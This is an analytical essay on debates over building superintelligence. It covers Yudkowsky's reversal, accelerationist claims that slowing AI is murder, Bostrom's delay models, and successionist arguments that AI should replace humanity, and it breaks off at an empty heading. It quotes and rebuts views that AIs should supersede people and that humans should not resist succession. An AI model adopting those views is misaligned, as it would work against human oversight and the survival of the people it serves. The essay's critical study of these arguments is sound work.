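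To design the fallback, he had to ask what morality would consist of in a machine. He came to think of an intelligent agent as having a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function, a rule that scores each result. To rate an action, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible result by its score and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Becoming more intelligent improves the agent's predictions but does not by itself change the scores. A superintelligence that gave points only for calculating digits of pi would become very good at acquiring computers and electricity, but it would never discover that it ought to leave some for people.

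His case for stopping, in late 2002, followed from this picture:

1. A superintelligence will steer the world towards whatever its utility function scores highly.
2. Intelligence alone does not give it a utility function that values people.
3. Very few of the possible utility functions would lead to a future that people would want, so a builder is unlikely to hit on one by luck.
4. A team that builds a superintelligence without knowing how to choose the right one will therefore probably kill everyone, including itself.
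5. Being more careful than rival teams does not help if the most careful team is still not careful enough.
6. So nobody should go ahead until they know how to do it safely.

The second step did the most to change Yudkowsky's mind because it removed his old argument's assumption that a superintelligence would find out what was right and do it. A philosopher could still defend that assumption by claiming that anyone who fully understands morality must be moved by it. Yudkowsky came to think he had confused an argument being right with it being able to compel every possible mind. Others object to the first step because a mind need not work by scoring outcomes. That objection weakens his new argument but doesn't make it safe to build a superintelligence, since another kind of mind might also fail to care about people.

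The fifth step was Yudkowsky's answer to the race argument, the claim that a team that slows down for safety will lose to one that does not. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he admitted that he used to make this argument himself. He thought researchers could easily imagine a rival beating them but could not really imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. They also had their reputations to protect. Anyone at an AGI conference who admitted "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once, and Yudkowsky thought that this had held him back more than his desire to reach the Singularity. A researcher who refuses to slow down may therefore seem deeply convinced but mostly be afraid of looking foolish.

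A commenter on the essay, apparently the AI researcher Shane Legg, challenged the sixth step. The commenter argued that anyone trying to make AGI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. Making it safe would also take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on safety first was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there was no point in arriving sooner with a system that destroys everyone. Both accepted that safety mattered, but they disagreed about whether researchers could learn how to make a machine safe before they began building it.

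### Two lines and the laboratories

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the most famous advocate of the Singularity in these years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated from the steady improvement of computers and predicted the Singularity for about 2045. Yudkowsky thought a Singularitarian had to act, but Kurzweil applied the word to anyone who understood what was coming and had thought about what it meant for their own life. If long-term trends will bring the Singularity on schedule, there is little need to hurry it, and there may seem to be little need to stop and make it safe.

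For several years the two camps shared a conference, the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held regularly from 2006 with help from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Outsiders could easily confuse the two. The journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky for Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil when they first spoke, and that conversation went badly. By then the institute's purpose had changed from the one in the 2000 plan. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines make themselves ever smarter. At the end of 2012 the institute handed the Summit over to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded,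 and it soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The founders of the leading AI laboratories had contact with both camps. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, and got to know Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has named Yudkowsky as a major reason for his interest in superintelligence, according to *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wants to stop both companies, and being interested in superintelligence does not commit someone to any particular future. Still, Yudkowsky's warnings seem to have persuaded some readers that superintelligence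 was possible and important, but not that they should wait to build it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that all these groups belong to one ideology, which they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Asterisk's critical reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes cosmism as nearly a synonym for Extropianism, and rationalism as a community that Yudkowsky founded. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists think that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

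In the Truthdig essay, Torres distinguishes the prediction that digital beings will soon replace biological ones from the moral claim that they should. Torres thinks nearly everyone in Silicon Valley's tech industry believes the prediction and many also accept the moral claim. The evidence is mostly statements and actions by prominent people. Altman, for example, signed up in 2018 with Nectome, a company that plans to preserve customers' brains so that others can upload them later. Such examples show that some powerful people hold these views, but not that nearly everyone in the industry does.

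Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the growing use of the word "successionism". Journalists apply it to people who want to hand the world over to AI systems that are separate from us. Torres argues that this usage hides a larger group who reject that idea but want to become humanity's successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres says posthumans replace the human species in either case.

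Torres recognises that someone might want posthumans to exist without wanting ordinary humans to disappear, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible and that ordinary humans would soon die out, because they would be useless to a posthuman civilisation and would use up resources it wanted.

That may be a good reason to fear posthumans, but it does not show that the people who hope for them want humanity to die out. People can want something without wanting its consequences, especially if they do not expect them. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote that uploaded minds "might someday" help humanity to transcend its physical limits, and warned that they carried risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out. On this evidence, Amodei is open to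 a posthuman future but does not insist on one.

Asterisk asks whether the label is informative, and calls the beliefs it covers only loosely connected. One difficulty is that it groups together people who are trying to stop each other, such as Altman, whose company is trying to build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to forbid it. These people also disagree about what they want to become. In an interview that Torres discusses in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Thiel said that he wanted people to be able to transform their whole bodies, but he did not want to be uploaded: "I'd rather have my body."

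Torres answers that members of one movement can fight bitterly over how to reach a shared goal. The thesis is largely right as a history of these groups' ideas. Yudkowsky traced Singularitarianism back to the Extropians, and he later influenced both the safety movement and the laboratories. But the label "TESCREAList" is very little help in predicting whether a particular person would accept a ten-year pause.

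### What Yudkowsky gave up and what he kept

Yudkowsky's hopes for the distant future changed much less than his plans. In a podcast interview that the Truthdig essay quotes, he said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike beings who cared about each other and were having fun, he "would ultimately make that trade-off." He added that people do not face this choice now. Elsewhere he said that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism but worried that "the organism won't be better".

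Twenty-five years earlier he had also been prepared to accept the end of humanity, but he would have let the superintelligence decide what was right. Now its goals have to meet a standard that he sets in advance, which makes him much harder to satisfy. His opposition to building superintelligence today is closer to Owen's vote than to Ruth's, because he objects to the danger and not to a mind greater than ours.

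He gave up much, including the rush to build AI and his principle that nobody should suppress a technology. No one paid him to do so or offered him a compromise. He was persuaded by arguments that started from his own hopes and showed that his plan would destroy them. The same kind of argument could in principle persuade an accelerationist who wants speed for the sake of longer lives or a thriving future.

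Yudkowsky is only one case, and an unusual one, since few people publish long essays about their own mistakes. Even he took six years to change course. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises him for making dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. His deadline of 2010 passed without a superintelligence or a nanotechnological war. A critic could say that he was just as certain after he reversed his conclusion.

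The evidence also doesn't establish that his ends were non-negotiable. In *Raised in Technophilia* he wrote that as a young man he had cared about one thing more than his own life, "The Future", which sounds like a sacred value. But every argument that changed his mind was about how to reach a good future, not whether to settle for a lesser one, so his reversal doesn't show whether he would have refused to settle.

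## Effective accelerationism and the claim that slowing AI is a moral crime

Yudkowsky gave up his case for haste in 2002, and twenty years later a new movement made a similar one. In May 2022 someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter. *Tech Strikes Back*, an article in The New Atlantis, reports that people there reacted with pleasure, criticism and bafflement. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then the movement had a much more powerful ally in Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm a16z. His October 2023 manifesto lists Jezos first among its "patron saints".

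Verdon argues mainly that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, so people should help intelligence to grow. Andreessen argues that any delay to AI kills people it would have saved. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), which Verdon and his pseudonymous co-author published that July, starts from the origin of life. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing and releasing that energy. Free energy is energy that can do work, and entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

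Living things do this, and do more of it as they multiply. Intelligence helps them find new resources. Companies and states bring many intelligent beings together, and capitalism moves resources to whichever of these groups use them best. On this view, people who build AI and let markets direct it are continuing a process that began before life did. Verdon and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe".

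The word "exponentially" comes from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with its reverse. A process that produces ten natural units of entropy is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse, which is why eggs break and do not reassemble. The theorem does not show that a future with more energy use is more likely than a different future with less. England extended it to compare different outcomes, but his result also depends on how easily matter can get from one state to another.

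Even if the physics were right, it would establish what is likely, not what is good. A reader made this point in a comment on the *Notes*. Suppose a doctor declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should nourish younger living things. He may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that is no reason to let her die. To get from the physics to their advice, Verdon and bayeslord must also assume that people should bring about whatever nature makes likely, and they don't defend that assumption.

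The premise also leads to the strange conclusion that someone who wanted only to produce entropy quickly should burn down a forest, since a wildfire releases the stored energy much faster than the living forest would. Verdon could answer that a living forest uses more energy over the centuries. But by that reasoning a cautious civilisation that survives is better than a hasty one that destroys itself, so the physics is no longer a reason to hurry.

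Verdon and bayeslord also change terms partway through their argument. They start with matter turning free energy into entropy, but by the time they recommend anything, civilisations are turning it into "utility". This matters because people have reason to want utility but no reason to want entropy. Some of the movement's defenders argue that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose, but if that were true, there would be little need to advocate acceleration.

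Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument about regulation. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They argue that governments understand a complex society too poorly to steer it, and that their rules reduce the variety that lets people discover what works. This is a sensible point about most technologies, but it assumes that someone survives each failed experiment and learns from it. People who want to slow AI worry about one that would kill everyone.

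Their replies to "AGI alarmists" mostly don't address that worry. They warn that holding civilisation in a "static equilibrium" would be catastrophic, which is a reason to oppose a permanent freeze but not a ten-year pause. They also expect higher forms of intelligence to flourish, but they say e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, so this offers humans little reassurance.

### Counting the deaths from delay

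Andreessen (2023) is more openly concerned with people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he insists that technology and markets serve humanity and could support a population of 50 billion or more. He writes that AI can prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it at all will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

Taken literally, the claim that slowing AI is murder is wrong. A murderer normally intends to kill, and a senator who votes for a pause to prevent a catastrophe does not intend anyone to die of heart disease. If failing to hasten a cure were murder, an investor who backed a photo-sharing app instead of a drug company would be guilty too. But it is hard to dismiss the weaker claim that delay may have victims and that people who propose it should take them into account.

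Those who call slowing AI a moral crime should also count the people whom rushing it might kill. Meyer (2023) objected in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* that Andreessen ignored the lives AI could end. By Yudkowsky's figures from 2000, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.9 percentage points. The threshold is lower with current figures, and lower still if AI would prevent only some deaths.

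About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. Let s be the share of deaths that AI would prevent and t the length of the delay in years. The delay costs 60 million × s × t lives. If it lowers the probability of human extinction by d, it saves an expected 8.2 billion × d lives. The two are equal when:

d = (60 million × s × t) ÷ 8.2 billion

If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.3 percent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the figure is 0.07 points, or about 1 in 1,400.

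| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that justifies one year | Cut that justifies ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.73 points | 7.3 points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.37 points | 3.7 points |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |

The top row is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because new drugs need trials and factories no matter how capable their inventor is. The sum should count only deaths that nothing but the delayed systems would have prevented, since a pause on the most powerful AI could still let people build safer cars and use existing models to look for medicines.

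Counting lives also gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at 9. Suppose AI gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from everyone. The 0.73-point threshold would then fall to about 0.18. If AI ended ageing, everyone would have centuries of life to lose, and counting lives would be about right. The threshold also falls when the risk of extinction is high, because some of the people early AI would save from disease would die in the catastrophe instead. At a 50 percent risk, the threshold roughly halves.

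None of this refutes an accelerationist who thinks the danger is tiny. If the risk of extinction is one in a thousand, no delay can reduce it by more than 0.1 percentage points, and a year's pause is not worthwhile unless AI would prevent few deaths. An accelerationist might also argue that a pause increases the risk by letting a less careful developer catch up. Then d is negative, and delay loses lives both by postponing AI's benefits and by making extinction more likely. These are good reasons to oppose a particular pause, but they depend on estimates that could be wrong.

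### Bostrom's two answers

The sums so far leave out everyone not yet born. Verdon and Andreessen both want life to spread to the stars, which seems to make delay far more harmful. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives such a delay would lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

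Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise the number of good lives should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, or 1 percent of that time. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one part in 100 million.

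An accelerationist who wants a universe full of flourishing minds therefore has a stronger reason for caution than one who cares only about people alive today. Verdon could avoid this conclusion by denying that a pause would make anyone safer, or by saying that machines could carry on without us.

Bostrom noticed in 2003 that speed matters more on a "person-affecting" view, which gives priority to people who exist or will exist anyway over those who might never be born. People alive now can enjoy the far future only if life-extending technology arrives before they die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to that view and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because 170,000 people already die every day.

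His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and that a successful launch would stop ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

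A higher life expectancy does not make a gamble acceptable. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When critics were appalled by the 97 percent figure, he replied that it came from a model that left out many important factors. He also said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

When he lets people choose a launch date, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. If research is very fast, the danger soon falls without a long wait, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. People's interests also differ, since someone of 85 has less time to wait than someone of 20.

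Bostrom's formula for the best delay, before he adds refinements, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For a risk of 10 percent that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. Bostrom sets m₀ at one in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match the 40 years that people have left. The expression then comes to 0.54, so under the formula it is best to launch at once.

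That death rate is too high for judging a short delay. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's daily figure implies. Most people alive today are young enough to wait a few years at little risk. With the actual rate of about 0.76 percent, the same formula gives a recommended wait of nearly five years. That rate would be too low for a delay of many decades, because today's population will grow old, but it suits the short pauses that politicians might consider.

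In Bostrom's more detailed models, researchers learn most about safety once they can test the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and he offers a way to calculate how long the pause should last. He warns that a badly run pause could drive work underground or become a permanent ban, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

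### Sacred value or rhetoric

Andreessen is much less accommodating. In his manifesto, he criticizes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He also calls the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe, "deeply immoral" and wants to jettison it "with extreme prejudice".

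This sounds like the outrage people express at a taboo trade-off. Risk management means weighing dangers against benefits, and someone who held progress sacred might object to the weighing itself, as Tetlock's participants objected to the hospital administrator's weighing.

But Andreessen was writing a manifesto, and people exaggerate in manifestos. Jones (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in it. One passage paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, another of the manifesto's patron saints, on the beauty of struggle. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) accepted most of the piece as an expression of his faith in technology but said he "jumps the shark" near the end. 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man, since most people like technology in general.

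Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He offers to help people who hold those ideas and tells them "the water is warm". People do not usually talk to murderers that way, so he probably chose the word "murder" for its force.

He also constantly appeals to consequences, promising cheaper goods, longer lives and more people to enjoy them. The murder claim looks like a consequentialist argument, so its conclusion should change if slowing AI would save more people than it killed. Yet he condemns any deceleration, however brief and whatever it might prevent. People with protected values show a similar insensitivity to quantity. Verdon and bayeslord come closer to stating a creed when they define e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

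These writings don't show whether either man would refuse payment. Both have money at stake. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Verdon founded the computing start-up Extropic, which Lonsdale mentions when introducing him in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Opposing a slowdown costs them nothing and may make them richer. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* takes the cynical view that e/acc gives a "thin philosophical veneer" to Silicon Valley's old impulses. But their beliefs may have come first, since people also invest in things they already believe in.

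Andreessen, Verdon and bayeslord don't say what level of risk or what evidence would make them accept slowing AI down. Andreessen does present himself as open-minded, saying that he is no utopian, favouring "testing ideas empirically", and quoting the physicist Richard Feynman against answers that nobody may question. Their silence is weaker evidence that their position is non-negotiable than a refusal would be, because people writing to recruit followers have little reason to list exceptions.

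An interviewer could learn more by asking opponents of delay whether they would accept a one-year pause if everyone agreed that it would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points. The pause would save an expected 410 million lives and lead to at most 60 million deaths. Anyone who opposes delay because it kills people should accept that pause, and someone who still refused would have to give a different reason.

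### What supporters say they want

Several prominent investors took up the label in 2023. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his social media profile, as did Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked the movement by name after the 2024 American election. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would host him as a star guest at his next forum on AI.

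Tan's version of effective accelerationism is mild. In a reply that Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes with some scorn, he called himself "a moderate Democrat and centrist" and said that the movement was nonpartisan and wanted as much "human abundance" as possible. A person can want that and still accept a safety test, because people have to be alive to benefit from abundance. Wanting abundance is also very different from wanting to serve the will of the universe, so we can't infer much from the label alone about what someone would refuse.

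Other supporters present the movement as a counterweight. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed Verdon, describes e/acc as a response to the "degrowth and doomer movements", and The New Atlantis presented accelerationism as an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* praises Verdon's physics and calls for a strong dose of libertarianism, but describes its author's own position as "more moderate in practice". People who take a strong position to offset an opposing one may soften it when the opposition weakens. Their refusals would then be closer to a bargaining posture than to a sacred value.

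Accelerationists' best historical example is nuclear power. Andreessen says that people invented the Precautionary Principle to stop it, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. If reactors would have replaced coal, excessive caution has probably killed many people through air pollution, and excessive caution about AI in medicine could also cause deaths. But a reactor accident cannot kill everyone, so the case for accepting the risks of nuclear power does not apply to a technology that might kill everyone.

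Supporters also argue that competing AI systems would keep each other in check better than a regulator could. That might work if no system gained a decisive lead and none had a reason to combine against people. Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism starts from a similar distrust of central control but favours technologies that help people protect themselves. Andreessen does not distinguish protective technologies from others. a16z was still promoting his manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted its podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it.

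## Successionism and the case for letting AI replace humanity

Andreessen wants AI to serve people, but Verdon is less attached to humans. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes Verdon as writing that "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. Successionists go further and would let AI replace humanity.

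Successionists think the future could go well with no people in it, which is different from expecting AI to take control, as many people in AI do. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expects a machine, he hopes a benevolent one, to rule people permanently. He told her it was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI. A handoverist approves of the outcome this man regrets, but may still want the AI to look after people forever.

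### Who has said what

The roboticist Hans Moravec put the idea in print in 1987. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Webb Wright, 2026) quotes him as expecting machines to grow into something beyond everything we know, "in whom we can take pride" when they call themselves our descendants. Moravec also expected people to move their own minds into code, so he doesn't fit neatly on either side of Torres's distinction between people who want to become posthuman and people who want separate machines to take over.

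AI Frontiers quotes Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that people should prepare for it without fear, and that "we should not resist succession". Asked about AI causing human extinction, he said he thought it would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

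All the evidence about Google co-founder Larry Page's views is second-hand. Page and Elon Musk argued about AI at a party in 2015, and the physicist Max Tegmark described the argument in his book *Life 3.0*. Its best-known line, that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step", is Tegmark's summary of Page's position. In Tegmark's account, Page wanted people to let digital minds go free and expected the result to be good, which is not the same as wanting humanity gone. Tegmark and Musk both recall Page accusing Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species for no good reason. Musk has often told the story to explain why he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, so he has a motive to make Page sound alarming.

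Daniel Faggella has said the most in his own words about AI succeeding humanity. In June 2025 he held an event in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor". About 100 people attended, according to WIRED's report, part of which the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Faggella argued at the symposium that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He had told the reporter beforehand that the event was not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity."

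Faggella held another invitation-only symposium that September. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella told him, "You're a brave man for entering this room!" The reports show that Faggella can draw an audience, but Carson's objection shows that not everyone who attended agreed with him.

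### Musk and the biological bootloader

In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

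*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected some of the reactions to Musk's comments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, thought that Musk had thrown away a mask. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood him to be claiming that people are building a "successor species". IBTimes UK (2026) was milder, reporting that Musk had recast his old warning while still pointing to the risks of AI.

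The post was probably in part a joke about the 2014 tweet. Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that Musk had just announced he would say "SI", the Trump administration's preferred term, instead of "AI". A supporter pointed out that Musk had been calling it that in 2014, and Musk replied with the line about bootloaders.

Musk may also have had a merger in mind. A collection of his sayings on organism.earth includes his earlier remark that people are "the biological bootloader for AI, effectively", and his hope that, at best, "we effectively merge with AI". If Musk counts people who merge with machines as part of the superintelligence, they would go to the stars with it.

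Musk's fullest statement falls between these interpretations. In an interview, he called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted people to be "along for the ride". But he also said it would be good as long as intelligence spread into the future, and that this would "ideally" include human intelligence. "Ideally" suggests that he prefers human survival but does not require it. This is a milder position than the one Marcus accused him of holding, but most people would still be alarmed to hear it from someone who owns an AI company.

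### The welfare argument

One case for succession starts from compassion, and it goes like this:

1. The more well-being conscious beings have in total, the better the world is.
2. It makes no difference whose well-being it is, or whether the being runs on cells or silicon.
3. AIs could be conscious, and could get far more well-being than people do from the same energy and materials.
4. So AIs could turn whatever people use into more well-being than people can.
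5. So the best future gives everything to AIs, and people should make way for it.

Anyone who accepts the starting points has to face the philosopher Robert Nozick's old "utility monster" objection. Nozick imagined a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else does that utilitarians would have to give it all of them. Suppose a society has 100 megawatts of power, people get one unit of well-being from each megawatt, and AIs get 1,000. An even split produces 50,050 units. Giving the AIs all the power produces 100,000 but leaves the people to freeze. Most readers conclude that something must be wrong with simply adding up well-being.

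Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom took the possibility of Nozick's utility monster seriously in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they called it a "super-beneficiary". They argued that total well-being would be much greater in a world of such beings than in one with life as we know it. A successionist can add that Nozick's example misleads by making us picture a single glutton. If the power instead supported a billion new minds, each enjoying a life as rich as the best human one, the choice would seem more like making room for a nation than feeding a monster. That makes the choice more appealing, but the people who lose the power would still freeze.

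Another objection is that value is always value to someone. A warm house is good for the family that lives in it, and it makes little sense to call it good for the universe. On this view, Sutton need not worry about holding the universe back, because the universe has no interests to frustrate. The objection does less damage to the welfare argument, since conscious AIs would enjoy their own lives once they existed. But if people never build them, nobody is deprived of anything, whereas the people they would replace already exist.

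Successionists have a good reply. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a being whose whole life was agony, even though it had no interests to protect before it existed. If the misery of possible beings counts against creating them, it is hard to explain why their happiness should count for nothing. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without agreeing. Still, people can value possible happiness without having to sacrifice existing people for it, just as a couple who think a child would have a good life need not evict their elderly parents to make room.

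Saying that a future would be better is also different from saying that people should bring it about. A surgeon who kills one healthy patient and gives the organs to five dying ones may increase total well-being, and most of us would still call it murder. Strict utilitarians would have to say that the surgeon's act could be right in principle, though they usually add that patients would soon avoid a hospital where doctors did this.

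The people now alive have the most to lose. A successionist might answer that nobody needs to die early, because people could have fewer children over several centuries while machines gradually took over, and each person could live out a comfortable life. But many people also want their families, languages and unfinished work to outlast them, and even a peaceful extinction would defeat those wishes. The plan also assumes that people would agree to it. Torres objects that supporters of an AI-run world have not thought hard about how the transition would happen when the vast majority of people do not want it. A slow, voluntary succession would need almost everyone's consent for generations, and a fast one would need force or deception.

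### Uncertainty about consciousness

The premise that AIs could be conscious is the one nobody can currently check. AI Frontiers mentions emerging evidence that models behave as if they feel pain and pleasure, but developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, so they could describe pain convincingly without feeling any.

In October 2026, Anthropic banned users from repeatedly acting cruelly towards its models. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, reported that Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, did not believe that language models were conscious but thought the ban was probably a good idea. Musk wrote that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". People can accept a precaution like this while doubting that it protects anyone, because it requires very little of them, but letting AI replace humanity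 would mean giving up the planet, which is too much to give up as a precaution.

A committed utilitarian might favor replacing humanity even while doubting that AIs are conscious. If conscious AIs would have 1,000 times as much well-being as people, then even a 1 percent chance that AIs are conscious makes a world of AIs ten times better in expectation. But this calculation only compares replacing people now with never replacing them, and leaves out the option of waiting to find out whether AIs are conscious.

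Suppose there is an even chance that a particular kind of machine is conscious. Handing over the future to such machines today would be equally likely to produce a universe full of happy minds or one with nobody in it. Now suppose that a century of research would settle the question and let researchers correct whatever the first design lacked. If the future lasts a billion years, waiting would use up one ten-millionth of it. Hurrying would make sense only if a century of human rule carried about a 50 percent risk of ruining everything. The same reasoning led Bostrom to put safety ahead of speed, and it gives a successionist who cares about well-being a strong reason not to hand over anything soon.

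The answer changes if researchers can never settle the question. But then a successionist would be asking people to die out for the sake of beings that might feel nothing, with no prospect of learning whether it was worthwhile.

### The evolutionary argument

The other case for succession doesn't need the machines to be happy:

1. More intelligent beings tend to win power and resources from less intelligent ones.
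2. People will build AIs more intelligent than themselves, and nobody can prevent it.
3. So AIs will end up with the power and resources, whatever people would prefer.
4. A successor that wins in this way is humanity's rightful heir, so people should not resist it.

David Shapiro, a writer who used to believe something like successionism, restates the case for it sympathetically in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He borrows three stages of life from Tegmark. Trees and insects are more or less limited to what is in their genes, people can learn but keep roughly the same bodies, and machines could redesign both their minds and their hardware. Shapiro says there is no scientific reason why people must always be superior to machines. He is right, but greater ability doesn't give machines a right to take over, just as a neighbour who would make better use of your house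 doesn't own it.

The claim that greater intelligence brings power is weaker than it seems. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular environment, which isn't always intelligence. People dominate chimpanzees, but bacteria have thrived for billions of years without brains. People also largely make the environment in which AIs spread. Companies copy the systems that customers pay for and governments can forbid some of them, much as farmers decide which cattle breed. That could change if AIs escaped human control, but then the argument depends on an escape that many researchers are trying to prevent.

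Webb Wright notes that the claim of inevitability also supports the most common excuse for racing, which is that if one laboratory doesn't build superintelligence, a rival will. Believing the claim can help make it true, because if every laboratory assumes that the others will never stop, none will stop, and each can point to the others as proof.

Like Verdon's appeal to the "will of the universe", the argument moves from what will happen to what is good. The man Teslo met separates the two questions, since he thinks AI rule is unavoidable but doesn't like it.

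Sutton could defend his advice without claiming that whatever wins is right. He might say that people would do better to prepare for a much more intelligent successor, because fighting it would fail and make the transition bloodier. That advice is sensible if the successor already exists and has the power to win, but much less sensible while people are still deciding whether to build it. At that stage, they can resist without violence by declining to build a superintelligence.

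### Faggella's conditions

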